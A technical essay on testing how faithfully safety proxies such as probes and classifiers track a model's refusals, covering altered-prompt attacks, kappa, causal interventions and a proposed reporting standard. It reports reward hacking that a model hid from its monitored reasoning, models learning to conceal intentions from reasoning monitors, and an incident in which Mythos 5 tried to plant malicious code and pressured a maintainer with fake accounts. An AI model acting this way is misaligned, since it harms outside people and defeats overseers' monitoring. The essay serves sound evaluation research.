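A researcher can test a proxy on altered prompts in two directions. A model-first test measures how often alterations that change the model's decision also change the proxy's. A proxy-first test does the reverse, starting with alterations that change the proxy's decision.

Success in one direction doesn't imply success in the other. Imagine 1,000 altered prompts whose originals both the model and the proxy refuse. After the alterations, the model complies with 50. The proxy outputs "comply" on 400, including 48 of those 50. The proxy's output therefore changed on 96% of the prompts that changed the model's decision (48 of 50), but the model's decision changed on only 12% of the prompts that changed the proxy's output (48 of 400). A proxy that rarely changes its output could have the opposite problem. If its output changed on only 10 prompts, all among the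 model's 50, the model's decision would have changed on all 10, but the proxy would have matched only 20% of the model's changes.

In this example, both scores come from the same 1,000 prompts. In practice, a tester usually searches for alterations that work on one system and then tries them on the other, so the two tests use different prompts. A search on the proxy tends to find errors specific to the proxy, especially if the proxy relies on different words than the model does. Chlenski and colleagues often found this difference between language models that gave the same answers.

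Which direction of agreement matters depends on the proxy's purpose. To find prompts that break the model, prompts that change the proxy's decision need to change the model's as well, because otherwise most of the prompts found will be useless. A proxy meant to warn that the model is about to comply with a dangerous request needs to change its decision whenever the model does.

Jagielski and colleagues used the original network to alter their images. Moshruba and Parsa used the copy, then counted how often the altered images changed the original network's decision. These are their results for ordinary networks, with queries chosen the same way as before.

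| Dataset | Agreement on test images | Altered images that changed the original's decision |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 96.1% | 52.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 77.5% | 84.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 24.4% | 43.7% |

The copy with the highest agreement didn't have the highest success rate, but the datasets aren't directly comparable because some networks are easier to disturb than others. The CIFAR-10 copy matched the original on only a quarter of the test images, yet its alterations changed the original's decision 44% of the time. Random alterations of the same size might have changed many of those decisions too, so a proxy-first test needs them as a baseline. The percentages also count every altered image, including any that didn't change the copy's own decision.

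A stricter version of the test required the original network to switch to one particular wrong class, and the success rate for digits was then only 11.4%. This version can't be used for a refuse-or-comply proxy, because a changed decision can only go to the one other class. It could be used with three labels (refusal, partial help and full compliance) by checking whether the model switches from refusal to whichever of the other two the proxy predicts.

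One copy of a spiking network learned from the network's single answer to each image, and a second copy learned from the most common of five answers. The copies agreed with the network on 90.3% and 90.2% of test images. But images altered using the first copy changed the network's decision 24.5% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the second. Noise in the training labels had apparently made the first copy worse in a way that didn't show up on the test images. Safety proxies might also benefit from training on the majority decision from several runs, even if their agreement on ordinary prompts stays the same.

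### Counting failed attempts

A model-first test can be misleading if it includes only alterations that worked on the model. Suppose a tester alters 200 prompts that the model and the proxy both refuse. The model wrongly complies with 100 of the altered prompts and still refuses the other 100.

| | Proxy outputs "comply" | Proxy outputs "refuse" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model complies | 90 | 10 | 100 |
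| Model still refuses | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Total | 175 | 25 | 200 |

On the prompts that worked, the proxy matches the model 90% of the time, which looks faithful. But it also outputs "comply" on 85 of the 100 prompts that failed. Over all 200 prompts, raw agreement is (90 + 15)/200, or 52.5%. The model complies half the time and the proxy outputs "comply" 87.5% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is

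$$0.5 \times 0.875 + 0.5 \times 0.125 = 0.5$$

and kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.525 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.05$$

The proxy responds to the alteration itself, and its output is almost useless for predicting whether the alteration will work on the model. The difference between 90 and 85 could easily be due to chance.

The proxy would be even less useful if most attempts failed. If 19 attempts failed for every one that succeeded, and the rates stayed the same, only about 5% of the proxy's "comply" outputs would be right.

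Collections of successful attempts are common because they are useful for other purposes. For instance, the red-team prompts that Cunningham and colleagues used to test their filters had all triggered a harmful answer. In a fidelity test, the model would therefore have made the same decision on every prompt, so no proxy could have a kappa above 0.

A fair test needs failed attempts as well as successful ones, with the same topics and kinds of alteration in both groups. Otherwise the proxy could tell the two groups apart by topic or style. Someone should also check a sample of the labels by hand, since automated judges can be unreliable on answers to altered prompts.

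### When training works against the proxy

Training can also cause a proxy to fail, by changing the model instead of the prompts. If a model's reward in training depends on a proxy's output, the model may learn to change that output without changing its behaviour. The reweighting bound doesn't apply after such training, because the original disagreement rate was measured on the model before it changed.

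Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn a high score without doing the task as intended. During training, the share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%, while related terms in its reasoning became 61% less common. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop.

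A monitor that flagged every mention of a shortcut would have caught 88.8% of shortcuts at the start and 63.6% at the end. The problem was probably growing, although counting only the related terms would have suggested that it was shrinking. If the 26% increase reflects the actual number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

The case shows that a signal can lose fidelity when training penalises it, even if nobody intended this. It is less informative about proxies for safety decisions, because the behaviour was taking shortcuts rather than refusing or complying, and the signal was text the model wrote. A probe reads activations, which may respond differently to training. The results also don't suggest that a proxy will degrade this way if it has no influence on training.

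The amount of optimisation pressure seems to matter. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, found that including a monitor of the model's reasoning in the reward could produce more capable and better-aligned agents when optimisation was light. With enough pressure, however, models learned to hide their intentions in their reasoning, according to thezvi's summary in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. A proxy that works after a short training run could therefore fail after a longer one.

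Researchers may need to repeat fidelity tests for new models even if no proxy influenced their training. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let people catch a model's bad behaviour. They found that many are weakening in frontier models, some faster than they had expected.

To measure how much agreement a safety proxy loses when it is used in training, a researcher could record the model's decisions on the same prompts before and after training and score the unchanged proxy against both sets. Repeating the training without the proxy in the reward would show how much of the loss came from ordinary changes in the model. The researcher could also train a new proxy on the updated model. If the new proxy matches the model well on fresh prompts, the old one was only out of date. If the new proxy also does badly, the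 information may have become harder to read, or the new decisions may be harder to predict.

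## Whether the proxy reads the decision or something that accompanies it

The tests so far compare a proxy's outputs with the target model's decisions. A probe can pass them by reading information that the model doesn't use to decide. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal signal, A, is high. Another signal, B, tracks whether the prompt mentions a weapon and matches A on 97% of prompts. A probe trained on the model's decisions could read B and still agree with the model 97% of the time, even though changing B inside the model would not change any decision.

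Activations contain a lot of information that a probe can read but that doesn't affect refusals. For example, Tsatsos's probes could detect harm in base models, before safety training had linked it to refusal.

### Controls from probing research

A probe may fit its training labels without reading the model's decision. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B has a weight for each of the 4,096 numbers in a token's activations. If it is trained on only 256 prompts, it can fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, as long as no prompt's activations are a weighted sum of the others'. Testing on new prompts catches this unless they share topics with the training prompts and the probe has memorised a label for each topic.

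A control task measures how much a probe can memorise. The researcher gives each topic a random label, such as "refuse" for cooking and "comply" for chemistry, and trains a second probe of the same kind on these labels, which stay the same in training and testing. The labels are unrelated to the model's decisions, so this control probe can score well only by recognising topics. Suppose the original probe scores 95% on the real decisions. If the control probe scores 90% on the random labels, the 95% is weak evidence that the activations encode the decision. If the control probe scores only 55%, memorised topics probably don't explain the 95%.

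A control task can't show whether the model uses the information. To test that, researchers remove the information and let the model continue. For a linear probe whose weights point in the direction $\hat{w}$ (scaled to length 1), they replace the activations $h$ with

$$h' = h - (\hat{w} \cdot h)\,\hat{w}$$

The probe then gives every prompt the same score. If the decisions stay the same, the model didn't need this direction at this point in the network. It may still have used the same information stored elsewhere, so the researcher should train a new probe on $h'$ and check whether it can still predict the decision.

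If the decisions do change, the removal may only have damaged the model, as may have happened when Yadav and colleagues erased political information. Removing random directions and testing the model on unrelated tasks help separate damage from a real effect on refusal.

### Sufficiency, necessity and specificity

An internal component is sufficient for refusal if changing it alone makes the model refuse prompts it would otherwise answer. It is necessary if removing it makes the model stop refusing. It is specific if the same change to other components of similar size and depth doesn't have the same effect.

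*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that one direction in activation space is both sufficient and necessary for refusal. Adding the direction made chat models refuse harmless instructions. Removing it from every layer and token made them comply with harmful requests that they had almost always refused before.

A signal can be sufficient for refusal without being necessary if the model has a backup. Suppose a model refuses when either signal A or signal B is high, and both are high on most harmful prompts. Neither is necessary on those prompts, because removing one leaves the other. A researcher who removed only A would see no change on those prompts and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it. Removing both would show that refusal depends on them, but the researcher would have to know about B. If the model instead refuses only when A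 and B are both high, each is necessary but not sufficient.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention copies an internal state from one prompt's run into another's. The copied values are ones that the model really produced, which makes the test less artificial than setting activations to zero. For a refusal probe, it could work like this:

1. Choose a prompt that the model answers, such as a question about baking bread, and one that it refuses, such as a request for bomb instructions.
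2. Run the model on the bomb request and save the activations that the probe reads, for example those at layer 15 on the last token.
3. Run the model on the bread question, overwrite the same activations with the saved ones, and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Repeat the run several times and record how often the model refuses.
5. Compare this with the probe's prediction. The probe now reads the activations from the bomb request, so it outputs "refuse".

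If the model refuses to discuss bread, the copied state carried the decision. If it explains how to knead dough, the probe's prediction was wrong, and the probe may be reading something that only accompanies refusal.

Copying the whole state is a weak test of the probe, because the copy includes everything that the probe ignores. At the last layer, the activations on the last token fully determine the next token's probabilities. Copying them would make the model start a refusal whatever the probe had been reading. With a linear probe, the researcher can copy only the part along the probe's direction:

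$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{bread}} + (\hat{w} \cdot h_{\text{bomb}} - \hat{w} \cdot h_{\text{bread}})\,\hat{w}$$

The probe's score is then the same as for the bomb request, and the rest of the bread question's activations stay as they were.

These experiments are based on causal abstraction. A researcher writes down a simple causal model, such as "the prompt determines judged harm, and judged harm determines refusal", and specifies which activations correspond to judged harm. The simple model is a good abstraction of the network if swapping those activations changes the network's decision in the same way that swapping judged harm changes the simple model's decision. This is stricter than requiring the same outputs, because the simple model must also predict the network's decision in runs that no prompt could produce.

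The usual score is the share of swaps that give the predicted result, and it depends on the choice of pairs. If the model makes the same decision on both prompts in 50 of 100 pairs, a swap that does nothing will still give the predicted result in those 50. It's better to report the pairs with different decisions separately.

Backups can make a swap fail even when the model uses the copied signal. A swap can also succeed when the model doesn't normally use that signal. Combining part of one state with the rest of another may produce a state unlike any the model normally computes, and later layers may respond to it in ways that never affect ordinary decisions. Swapping along random directions gives a baseline for this effect.

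### A causal test of neuron rankings

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for ranking a language model's neuron rows by importance. A neuron row is the set of weights that computes one output number of a layer, and setting the row to zero removes its contribution to the layer's output.

The first experiment, on general language ability, compared seven rankings on five models. One was random. Three used simple statistics: the size of the weights, the average activation, and Wanda, which multiplies weights by the size of their inputs. Two used attribution methods, LRP and IG, to estimate how much each row contributed to the model's output, and the last combined them.

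Eswar and colleagues silenced the 30% of rows that each method ranked least important, then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. They also checked how repeatable five of the rankings were by correlating the order from 8 text samples with the order from 128. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Ranking method | Rank correlation | Perplexity after silencing |
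|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| IG | 0.965 | 98 |
| LRP and IG combined | 0.945 | 66 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |

The average-activation ranking was almost perfectly repeatable, but it measured a property with little connection to importance. Silencing the rows it ranked as unimportant made Llama 3.1 predict text worse than a model that gives all of the roughly 128,000 possible tokens equal probability, which would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Similarly, a probe could have nearly the same weights after every training run without capturing anything the model uses.

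In their second experiment, Eswar and colleagues studied refusal in three Llama 3 chat models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and in Qwen3 8B. They used pairs of harmful and harmless prompts on five topics to find rows that pushed the refusal margin towards compliance, and did so more on the harmful prompts. Silencing these rows should make the model refuse more.

The unedited Llama 3.1 8B refused 48.8% of the harmful prompts about hate and 2.4% of those about legal matters. Editing the model using the three attribution rankings raised refusals to between 82% and 95% on hate and crime, while the model refused at most 8% of the matching harmless prompts. The average-activation ranking lowered refusals on all five topics, to 12.4% on hate.

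These increases might only show that the rows chosen from the rankings were in the right layers, so Eswar and colleagues built three random sets of rows for each topic, each with the same number of rows in each layer as the LRP set.

| Topic | Share of rows silenced | Refusals, LRP's rows | Refusals, random rows in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
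| Adult content | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The choice of rows clearly mattered, at least for LRP on this model, the only combination with a random-row control. On hate, the comparison with random rows overstates the effect of the edit, because silencing random rows lowered refusals below the unedited model's 48.8%. Silencing LRP's rows gave a refusal rate 54 percentage points higher than silencing random rows, but only about 33 points higher than the unedited model's.

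The edits had large side effects. Those for medical and legal topics reduced the models' scores on school maths problems to about zero, so the results for those topics may reflect a broken model more than a change in refusal. The edits for hate and crime lowered those scores by 22 to 34 points. Refusals of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts from OR-Bench rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The edits had apparently made the model more sensitive to how dangerous a prompt sounds, as well as to whether it is harmful.

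The labels are also a problem because the refusal margin detects typical refusal openings, and the classifier that labelled the answers is sensitive to them too. A model that had only learned to open with "Unfortunately" could pass. Eswar and colleagues consider this unlikely because the effect carried over to SORRY-Bench, which has 45 other categories of harmful request. But new requests don't help much if the same classifier labels the answers. They agree that a judge tested on more varied refusals would be the definitive check.

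### Whether refusal has a single location

LRP and IG both produced refusal, but with largely different rows. Of all the rows in the top 1% of either ranking, only 3% to 6% were in both, for every topic in all four models. Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, with many different sets of rows sufficient to produce it. They do not claim that any set is necessary.

The evidence for redundancy is incomplete because the rows shared by both sets may account for much of the effect. Two random sets of this size would share only 1% of their rows, so the overlap was well above chance. A stricter test would silence only the rows that one method picked and the other didn't. Eswar and colleagues made a similar comparison for general language ability and found that rows picked by LRP alone were especially informative, but none of the five rankings in their refusal experiment isolates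 such rows.

Redundant rows are also compatible with a single refusal direction, because many rows can influence the same direction in a later layer. Silencing different rows would then have the same result, and refusal could have one location in activation space but many in the weights. Eswar and colleagues cite other work that found several independent refusal directions, so even the single location in activation space is disputed.

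If refusal is redundant, meaning that more than one signal can produce it, a probe can read one sufficient signal and miss the others. In the earlier example with a backup, a probe on A would match the model on most harmful prompts, and it would pass a causal test because raising A would make the model refuse. But if an attack suppressed A and left B high, the model would still refuse while the probe output "comply".

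### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

If a refusal probe reads something other than the decision to refuse, it is most likely the model's judgement of harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that the two are partly separate inside chat models. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template text that closes the user's turn. When that template text was removed, models refused harmful requests much less often, which suggested that the decision sometimes forms in that text.

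The researchers first located two clusters of activations at each point, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. Harm and refusal go together in these clusters, so they can't show which of the two the activations encode. The model's mistakes are informative because in those cases it answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

| Request | Closer cluster at the end of the request | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
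|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless, but refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

The activations therefore tended to track the request's harmfulness at the end of the request and the model's decision at the end of the prompt. A probe trained on harmful requests the model refused and harmless requests it answered could detect either one, depending on which token's activations it used, and an ordinary test set wouldn't show which.

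Clustering shows only correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also changed the activations. They calculated a harmfulness direction at the end of the request. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so that test couldn't distinguish the two. They then appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. With this question, a judgement of harm leads to "Certainly", while a push towards refusal leads to "No".

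When the model was asked whether a harmless request was harmful, adding the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Zhao and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the refusal direction doesn't alter the judgement of harm. But in an example from their slides, adding the refusal direction changed the answer for a bomb-making request from "Certainly" to "No". It's more likely that the direction simply promotes words like "No" than that the model now judged bomb-making harmless. In that case, a "No" on a harmless request is weak evidence about the model's judgement. The experiment shows that the two directions have different effects, but not that adding the refusal direction leaves the judgement of harm intact.

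A reader raised a related objection under *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' post about the work. The reader argued that answering "No" to a question isn't declining to answer it, so the refusal direction may not produce real refusals. The researchers replied that the direction may act shallowly, by eliciting refusal words. If so, a probe that reads it might detect that the model is about to say "Sorry" rather than that it has decided to withhold help. The distinction matters for replies like GPT-5's to the pyrotechnics prompt, which began with "Sorry" and then offered some help.

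Zhao and colleagues also built a filter, Latent Guard, from the harmfulness signal. On harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, Latent Guard flagged 75% as harmful, compared with 17.8% for LlamaGuard 3. Qwen2 had complied with these prompts, so if a flag counts as a prediction that Qwen2 will refuse, the ranking would reverse, with a fidelity of 25% for Latent Guard and 82.2% for LlamaGuard 3.

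A similar gap appears between languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measures how well a harmfulness direction separates harmful from harmless prompts, and separately tests whether adding or removing that direction changes refusals. It concludes that in languages with little training data, models still represent harm but fail to act on it. A harm probe that matched a model's refusals in English could therefore predict many refusals that don't happen in those languages.

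How closely refusal follows judged harm also depends on training. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that links the harm and refusal directions to make models safer. In a model trained this way, the same harm probe might be a better proxy for refusal.

### Judging an action harmful and doing it anyway

An incident at AISI shows a gap between judgement and action in a more capable model. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

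Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation with simulated tools. They stopped the original run just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and took the summary the model uses to keep track of a long task. They added as many as 16 pieces of evidence to the summary that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They either let the model continue from each edited summary or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

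With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Anyone who used its answers as a proxy would have expected it to stop. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 samples, so a direct prohibition changed its decision much more than evidence about harm did.

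Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The result partly depends on the question, because the gap was clear in only three models when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real. The one model that did not attack, Claude Opus 5.5, may have refrained partly because it more often suspected that it was in an alignment test.

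One explanation is that the model makes the judgement only when asked, and never made it while working. In runs where the models attacked, they considered harm to real people or systems in their written reasoning only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. A correct answer to a direct question shows that a model can judge harm, but not that it used this judgement in its decision.

Järviniemi and colleagues also suspect motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human developers use such files too. All the invalid reasons the researchers recorded supported continuing the attack. If the decision shapes the stated judgement, the two can agree even though the judgement did not cause the decision. The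 evidence comes from simulated hacking tasks, so the gap may be smaller when a model answers or refuses a single prompt.

### When matching behaviour is enough

Many people who use proxies don't need to know how the model decides. If a company wants to estimate how often a model will refuse next week's prompts, and those prompts resemble last week's, a proxy that reads a signal accompanying the decision is enough. It is also enough for a tester who uses it to find promising attacks and then tries each one on the real model, because the proxy's mistakes only waste time. Eswar and colleagues make a similar distinction for their rankings. They hold that editing a model requires sufficiency and specificity, while a claim to have found the mechanism also requires necessity.

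Behavioural agreement is not enough if the proxy reads an accompanying signal that could later stop matching the decision. Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on its internal representation of harm. A probe that reads this representation could closely match the model's refusals before such training, but still output "refuse" after the model has started to comply.

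Changed circumstances can have the same effect without any retraining. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 simulated hacking scenarios in which a model could attack someone outside the task. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code to such a target, so a proxy that always predicted "no delivery" would have matched both perfectly. But when GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as the attack's difficulty, while Opus 5.5's mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. If these reasons drove the decisions, the proxy is more likely to fail for GPT-5.5 than for Opus 5.5 once an attack becomes easier.

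A researcher could check this without access to activations by removing the obstacles and running the scenarios again. Behavioural tests can therefore replace causal ones when the researcher knows which conditions will change and can recreate them. Causal tests are most useful when the change is hard to anticipate, as with a new style of attack, or when the claim is about the model's reasons.

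## Fidelity criteria for proxies used in safety work

Dembinsky and colleagues found no standard way to evaluate explanations of AI models, and there doesn't appear to be one for safety proxies either. The eight items below are a proposed standard. Nobody has yet tested whether following them leads people to choose better proxies.

The proposal separates two kinds of disagreement. A missed compliance is a prompt that the model answers although the proxy outputs "refuse". A missed refusal is a prompt that the model refuses although the proxy outputs "comply". To someone watching for harmful answers, a missed refusal is a false alarm. (The signal-detection scores described earlier treat refusal as the event to detect, so there a false alarm is the opposite error.)

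### The eight items

1. State the target and the use, including how partial refusals count. When Gondil counted only full refusals, Llama 3.1 405B predicted its own decisions better than GPT-5.2 did (79.7% against 56.8%), which reversed their order. The choice of reference matters for judges too. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes one that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.
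2. Give the ceiling for each group of prompts, because the model's own randomness varies so much by topic, as Larsen's self-harm and copyright prompts showed.
3. Publish the full table of agreements and disagreements for each group. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models go along with research misconduct, two judges agreed on 96.3% of answers overall but on 92.4% for covert prompts. The direction of errors also varies. Of Claude Sonnet 4's 63 wrong self-predictions, 60 were missed compliances, while GPT-5.2's 100 errors split 45 to 55. If the prompts are safe to release, researchers should publish the decisions prompt by prompt, as Goel and colleagues urge for benchmarks.
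4. Compare the proxy with the baselines: a constant answer, a harm classifier, a text-only classifier and another language model. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows what can happen otherwise. A common reliability score was 0.522 for a judge that got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong, and 0.523 for verdicts with no errors at all.
5. Report boundary prompts separately, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's self-predictions were 95.7% accurate overall but only about 78% accurate on unstable requests. *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests when AI agents ask before acting, already gives paraphrases and boundary cases their own tables, though it has only eight boundary cases.
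6. Measure both directions on error-seeking inputs, and include the failed attempts. Moshruba and Parsa's copy of a digit classifier matched the original on 96% of test images, but only 53% of the alterations built on the copy changed the original's decision.
7. Run a causal test if the claim is about the model's internals, and don't require one otherwise. Klabunde and colleagues point out that models with similar outputs can have dissimilar internal representations.
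8. Repeat the measurement after every model update. Paired training data cut one model's refusals of legitimate political prompts from 32.9% to 4.2%. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) warns that its own results on judges may not hold after March and April 2026, because companies change the models they host.

### What the proposal borrows

Much of this list comes from proposals for language-model judges. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions for anyone who uses a judge. The questions cover what the judge measures, which baselines it was compared with, whether the test set includes hard cases, whether results are reported separately for subgroups, and how often the judge will be re-evaluated. Items 1, 3, 4, 5 and 8 adapt these questions to proxies.

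Zhu proposes four reporting lines, one of which gives the judge's two error rates separately. Zhu's judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Its average error rate of 4.7% doesn't show that almost all of its errors came from accepting missing points.

Reporting by group has a precedent in monitoring research, where Kramár and colleagues gave separate miss rates for short, long and multi-turn attacks. The proposal also adopts advice from Dembinsky and colleagues' work on explanations, which is to compare scores with those of naive alternatives.

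Neither Chehbouni and colleagues nor Zhu asks for a ceiling based on the target's randomness, tests in both directions on altered inputs, or a causal test. Judges are usually compared with a fixed reference answer, so they need these checks less. A safety proxy is compared with another model's decision, which can vary between runs, change under attack and have several possible internal causes.

A published standard may not change much by itself. Medicine has had guidelines for agreement studies for years, including GRRAS. But *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) cites a review that found researchers rarely reported confidence intervals in 49 studies on reading fetal heart-rate traces.

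### Which items matter for which use

Every use needs a stated target and a full table. The other items vary in importance.

| Use | Most costly disagreement | Other essential items |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining behaviour | Either kind, on the decisions that need explaining | Baselines, boundary prompts |
| Cheap monitoring for harmful answers | Missed compliance | Both directions, repeats after updates |
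| Estimating robustness | Missed compliance | Ceiling, both directions with failed attempts |
| Locating a mechanism | A predicted change that doesn't happen in the causal test | Causal test, baselines |

A surrogate is only useful as an explanation if it reproduces the behaviour it is meant to explain. If the aim is to explain why a model refuses harmless medical questions, a surrogate that misses most of those refusals has failed, however well it matches the model elsewhere. Comparing the surrogate with a harm classifier is essential because a surrogate that only detects harm can't explain those refusals.

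In monitoring, a missed compliance lets a harmful answer go out unreviewed, while a false alarm usually takes only a few minutes to review. False alarms can still make a monitor unusable if there are too many of them. If a service handles a million prompts a day and the monitor raises false alarms on 1% of them, reviewers have 10,000 more cases to read every day.

When a proxy predicts refusal but the model complies, the model looks more robust than it is. This error and the opposite error matter much less if a tester uses the proxy only to find candidate attacks and then tries each one on the model.

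For a claim about mechanism, the most serious failure occurs when swapping internal states changes the proxy's output but not the model's decision. The opposite failure, where only the model's decision changes, may point to a backup signal that the proxy doesn't read.

### How much data the scores need

All of these scores come from a sample of prompts, so they need confidence intervals. The easiest way to find kappa's interval is bootstrapping. The researcher draws 1,000 prompts at random from the 1,000 in the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculates kappa. After doing this several thousand times, the researcher takes the middle 95% of the kappa values as the interval.

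In the earlier table, the model refused 50 of 1,000 prompts and the proxy flagged 40. Raw agreement was 95%, with an interval of about 93.6% to 96.4%. Kappa was 0.42, with a far wider interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.55, because kappa depends mostly on the 70 prompts that the model refused or the proxy flagged.

Vanbelle and colleagues suggest resampling when agreement is above 0.90, where the usual formula based on a bell curve can perform poorly. They also warn that common statistics packages often calculate kappa's error as if the true kappa were zero, which tends to make the interval too narrow. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) compared several kinds of interval and found the simple percentile method described above was the most robust.

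A proxy that gets one wording of a request wrong will often get the others wrong too, so three wordings of one request are not three independent pieces of evidence. *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data* describes how to account for this dependence by resampling whole clusters. Here, each draw would pick a request and include all its wordings.

Accounting for clusters of related questions can greatly increase the standard error. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated standard errors for a set of maths questions that each appear in many languages, much like a set of paraphrases. The standard error was 0.86 percentage points when all the questions were treated as independent and 1.62 points after clustering. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, it tripled. Miller therefore recommends reporting the number of clusters next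 to the number of questions.

Error consistency, a kappa statistic for whether two systems err on the same items, needs even more data. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) found by simulation that its confidence interval is still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. They recommend at least 1,000 items and an accuracy of no more than 90%, because systems that are nearly always right make few errors to compare. A target model that matches the harm labels on 97% of prompts well exceeds that limit. Adding prompts of the kinds on which the model often departs from the labels would help, as long as the researcher reports them separately.

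Resampling fails if the proxy and the model never disagree, because every resample then also has 100% agreement and the interval has no width. The rule of three covers this case. If the true disagreement rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no disagreement in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

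If the proxy and the model agree on all 300 independent prompts, the rule of three puts the true disagreement rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. If the 300 prompts are 100 requests in three wordings each, and the wordings always behave alike, there are only 100 independent tests and the limit is about 3%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report that an operation has never gone wrong for them.

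The rule assumes that prompts are drawn at random from the same source as the test set, so, like average agreement, it doesn't cover prompts that someone finds by searching. If a proxy disagrees with the model on 0.5% of prompts, a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing no disagreement, but someone who tries 1,000 such prompts has a 99% chance of finding at least one.

A researcher can apply the rule to whole searches instead. If 60 independent runs of one search method find no disagreement, the researcher can be 95% confident that another run has less than about a 5% chance of finding one. This bound doesn't apply to other search methods.

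### A scorecard for two proxies

Suppose a researcher tests two proxies, A and B, against the same target model. The test set has 4,000 ordinary prompts, half harmless and half openly harmful, and 300 boundary prompts, made up of 100 requests in three wordings each. The researcher also takes 300 harmful prompts that the model and both proxies refuse, alters them to attack the model, and keeps the failed attempts in the set. The researcher compares each proxy with a single run of the model and uses separate runs to estimate the ceilings.

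| Prompts | Model refuses | Model complies | A: missed refusals | A: missed compliances | B: missed refusals | B: missed compliances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 40 | 1,960 | 10 | 10 | 18 | 22 |
| Openly harmful | 1,920 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 82 | 18 |
| Boundary | 150 | 150 | 30 | 84 | 33 | 27 |
| Altered | 240 | 60 | 9 | 51 | 30 | 12 |

These counts give the following scores, with kappa in brackets.

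| Prompts | Ceiling | Best constant answer | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 99.6% | 98.0% | 99.0% (0.74) | 98.0% (0.51) |
| Openly harmful | 99.4% | 96.0% | 99.0% (0.87) | 95.0% (0.53) |
| Boundary | 86.0% | 50.0% | 62.0% (0.24) | 80.0% (0.60) |
| Altered | 92.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% (0.15) | 86.0% (0.61) |
| All 4,600 | 98.1% | 51.1% | 95.3% (0.91) | 94.7% (0.89) |

A scores higher than B overall on both raw agreement and kappa, but only because most of the prompts are ordinary. With half as many ordinary prompts and the same error rates, B would lead 93.4% to 92.5%.

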